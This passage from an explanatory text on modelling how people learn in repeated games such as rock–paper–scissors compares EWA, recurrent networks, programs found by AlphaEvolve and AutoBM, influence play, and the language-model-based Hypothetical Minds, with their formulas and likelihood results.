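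### Using a flexible model to find what a simple one misses

A learning rule may predict choices badly because people are close to random or because the rule leaves out something predictable. Comparing the rule with a more flexible model, such as a recurrent neural network, can help tell which. The network processes the history one round at a time, updates a set of numbers that summarize it and gives a probability for each possible next move, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which features of the history matter. If the network predicts new games better than the rule does, people's choices must contain regularities that the rule misses. This comparison doesn't identify those regularities, and a better model might find more.

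Wang and colleagues compared such a network with three other models. The simplest was the equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one-third. Another was an extended version of EWA with separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, so it can represent a habit such as switching to paper after losing with rock. A second set of attractions, for the opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move.

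Wang and colleagues found the remaining model with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits computer programs to improve their scores. The search began with a program that always gives the equilibrium prediction. Each new program could have up to ten adjustable parameters, and its score depended on how well it predicted people's choices and how simple its code was. The search used half the games. They tested all the models on the other half, estimating each model's parameters on some of those games and scoring its predictions on the rest.

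The measure was normalized likelihood, the typical probability that a model assigns to the moves people actually make. The equilibrium scores exactly 1/3, and all the other models scored substantially higher. The best AlphaEvolve program predicted people's moves significantly better than the extended EWA model (p < 0.001) and about as well as the neural network.

Giving EWA a memory for sequences was therefore not enough, possibly because 300 rounds spread over 81 histories leave an average of fewer than four rounds for each. The model also has to learn what to play after each history separately, whereas a person who realizes that the opponent is copying them can use this whether they last played rock, paper or scissors.

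### The simplest good program

Many AlphaEvolve programs predicted people's moves about equally well, so Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. That program combines a form of reinforcement learning with a running estimate of how often the opponent plays each move.

The program stores 27 values, one for each combination of the player's last move $m$, an opponent's move $j$ and the player's next move $k$. If $s_j$ is the recent share of move $j$ in the opponent's play, the score for the next move is

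$$V_k = \sum_j s_j\,Q(m, j, k).$$

A version of the logit rule turns these scores into probabilities. After the round, the program moves the values behind the chosen action towards a number that represents a win, a tie or a loss, and ignores what the other actions would have earned. It can adjust at different speeds for results that were better or worse than expected. Old values fade, and choices become more random after a surprising result.

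If the shares $s_j$ react very quickly, almost all the weight falls on the opponent's latest move, and the score depends on both players' moves in the last round. The score depends mainly on the player's own last move and how often the opponent has played each move overall if the shares react slowly.

The program includes no count of which opponent's move tends to follow which, yet it can still learn to beat some sequences. Consider an opponent who always copies the player's last move. After paper, the player should choose scissors, and the program learns this because scissors keeps winning in that situation. A player can thus seem to have detected the opponent's pattern after merely learning which of their own moves to play next. (The programs that best described Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, language models that won more often than people, did count what the opponent played after particular moves.)

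The program also has a bias that Wang and colleagues describe as a tendency to repeat one's last move, but in their published code it applies to the move before that. This may be a useful regularity or an accident of the search, which is a reason not to read every line of the program as a description of how people think. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim that they show how people decide.

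These results come from one game and from programmed opponents. A player who discovers how to beat a predictable opponent becomes predictable too, so play between two people may have fewer patterns for a model to capture. Wang and colleagues tested one of their programs for a language model on games with all payoffs multiplied by ten, and its likelihood fell from 0.491 to 0.462, but this is a small change to the same game.

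They also fitted one set of parameters to everyone, because most people played only one game. If players spot the pattern suddenly but at different times, the average win rate will rise gradually even though nobody learned gradually. Differences between players can also make a person's own past moves look more important than they are, as Wilcox showed for pooled estimates of reinforcement learning.

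The main test measured round-by-round prediction. Wang and colleagues gave the program the real history before sampling each move, and the resulting win rates were close to those observed. The program might drift away from human play if it had to generate its own history, as self-tuning EWA did in the Bonn games.

### Habits and influence on the opponent

A second automated search, AutoBM, produced a model that includes no beliefs about the opponent. In *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues used data from 500 repeated games of rock–paper–scissors, of 50 rounds each. AutoBM has a language model propose formulas in words and symbols. It then fits their parameters, examines where they predict badly and combines the more successful terms into new formulas.

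| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBM | 1.074 | 44.3% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.095 | 35.9% |
| Fictitious play | 1.099 | 33.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.099 | 33.3% |

Lower values in the middle column are better. Fictitious play predicts no better than guessing, while the move AutoBM rates most likely is correct 44% of the time. The gain looks smaller when measured by likelihood. A value of 1.074 corresponds to a typical probability of 34.2% for the observed move, compared with 33.3% for the equilibrium. The two measures are consistent, because a model that gave the move it rated most likely a probability of 44% in every round and split the rest evenly would score about 1.073. A model can therefore find a real pattern in people's choices while most of each choice remains unpredictable.

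AutoBM's formula gives each move a score with three terms:

$$u(a) = \theta_1 \sum_{\tau=0}^{s-1} \theta_2^{\,s-1-\tau}\,I_\tau(a) \;-\; \frac{\theta_3}{c}\sum_{\tau=s-c}^{s-1} I_\tau(a) \;+\; \frac{\theta_4}{c}\sum_{\tau=s-c}^{s-1} v_\tau I_\tau(a).$$

Here $s$ is the current round, $I_\tau(a)$ is 1 if the player chose $a$ in round $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_\tau$ is 1 after a win and −1 after any other result. The first term makes players more likely to repeat earlier moves, especially recent ones. The second makes them less likely to repeat moves from the last $c$ rounds, and the third favours moves that won in those rounds. A player's last move therefore adds $\theta_1 - (\theta_3 - \theta_4)/c$ to its own score if it won and $\theta_1 - (\theta_3 + \theta_4)/c$ otherwise, a gradual form of win-stay, lose-shift.

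The second term resembles people's tendency to even out their recent choices, which may be part of what the standard learning rules miss. The comparison did not include EWA, though. Two other automated search methods given the same budget of candidate models reached only 1.091 and 1.094, so the better fit depended on how AutoBM searched as well as on its use of a language model.

People may also consider how their own moves will affect the opponent. In the running example, a row player who has just chosen U might expect the column player to respond by moving towards R. Fictitious play doesn't account for this, but a model called "influence play" does, by adjusting the player's beliefs after each of their own moves.

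Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested influence play in a game in which an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people played the employee for 150 rounds. They believed the employer was another person, but it was a program designed to anticipate their expectations. Influence play fitted their choices better than fictitious play, reinforcement learning or an equilibrium model without learning.

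The model's estimated log-likelihood for new data was 60 points better than the equilibrium model's, with a standard error of 25.6. Over about 10,000 choices, this raises the typical probability of the observed action from about 54.1% to 54.4%. The result suggests that some people anticipate their influence, but accounting for this makes their next choice only slightly easier to predict.

### Why people miss longer patterns

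A player who fails to exploit a pattern may never have thought of the right rule. Alternatively, they may have thought of it but failed to check it properly, or have known it but struggled to work out the best reply. Cross and colleagues examined these possibilities with Hypothetical Minds, a program that uses a language model to propose descriptions of the opponent's strategy. It predicts the next move from each description and updates the description's value $V$ by

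$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a value passes 0.7, the program relies on that description and stops proposing new ones until the value falls again.

Like people, the program did well against most of the simple opponents, much less well against those whose moves depended on the last result, and no better than chance against the most complex one. But people easily beat the opponent that copied the player's last move, while the program usually failed against it. The program is only a rough model of human play, since its win rates across the seven opponents typically differed from people's by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 points between two halves of the human sample.

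The program's main difficulty was generating the opponent's rule. When Cross and colleagues gave it that rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. It did nearly as well when it had to choose the right rule from a list of seven, so it could check rules and act on them.

The program did better when given a hint to watch whether the opponent's behaviour changed after a win, a loss or a tie. With this hint, it won 67% and 72% of rounds against the two opponents in the middle group. Evaluating nine descriptions worked little better than evaluating one, though the program did need to remember at least one earlier description. Making its proposals more random lowered its win rates.

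The program struggled against the most complex opponent even when it knew the rule, whose description covered nine cases in 352 words. At least part of the difficulty here seems to be in applying the rule.

The same explanation might hold for people. It would fit their poor results in games that gave them plenty of data, and Shachat and Swarthout's view that people respond strongly once they detect something to exploit. When Brockbank and Vul asked players after the last round to describe the opponent's strategy, players who had missed the pattern sometimes said it was random or fixed.

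But Cross and colleagues gave the rules and hints only to the program. Giving people the same hint about results would directly test whether their main problem is failing to think of the right rule. If their win rates stayed near 40%, the main problem would have to be something else.
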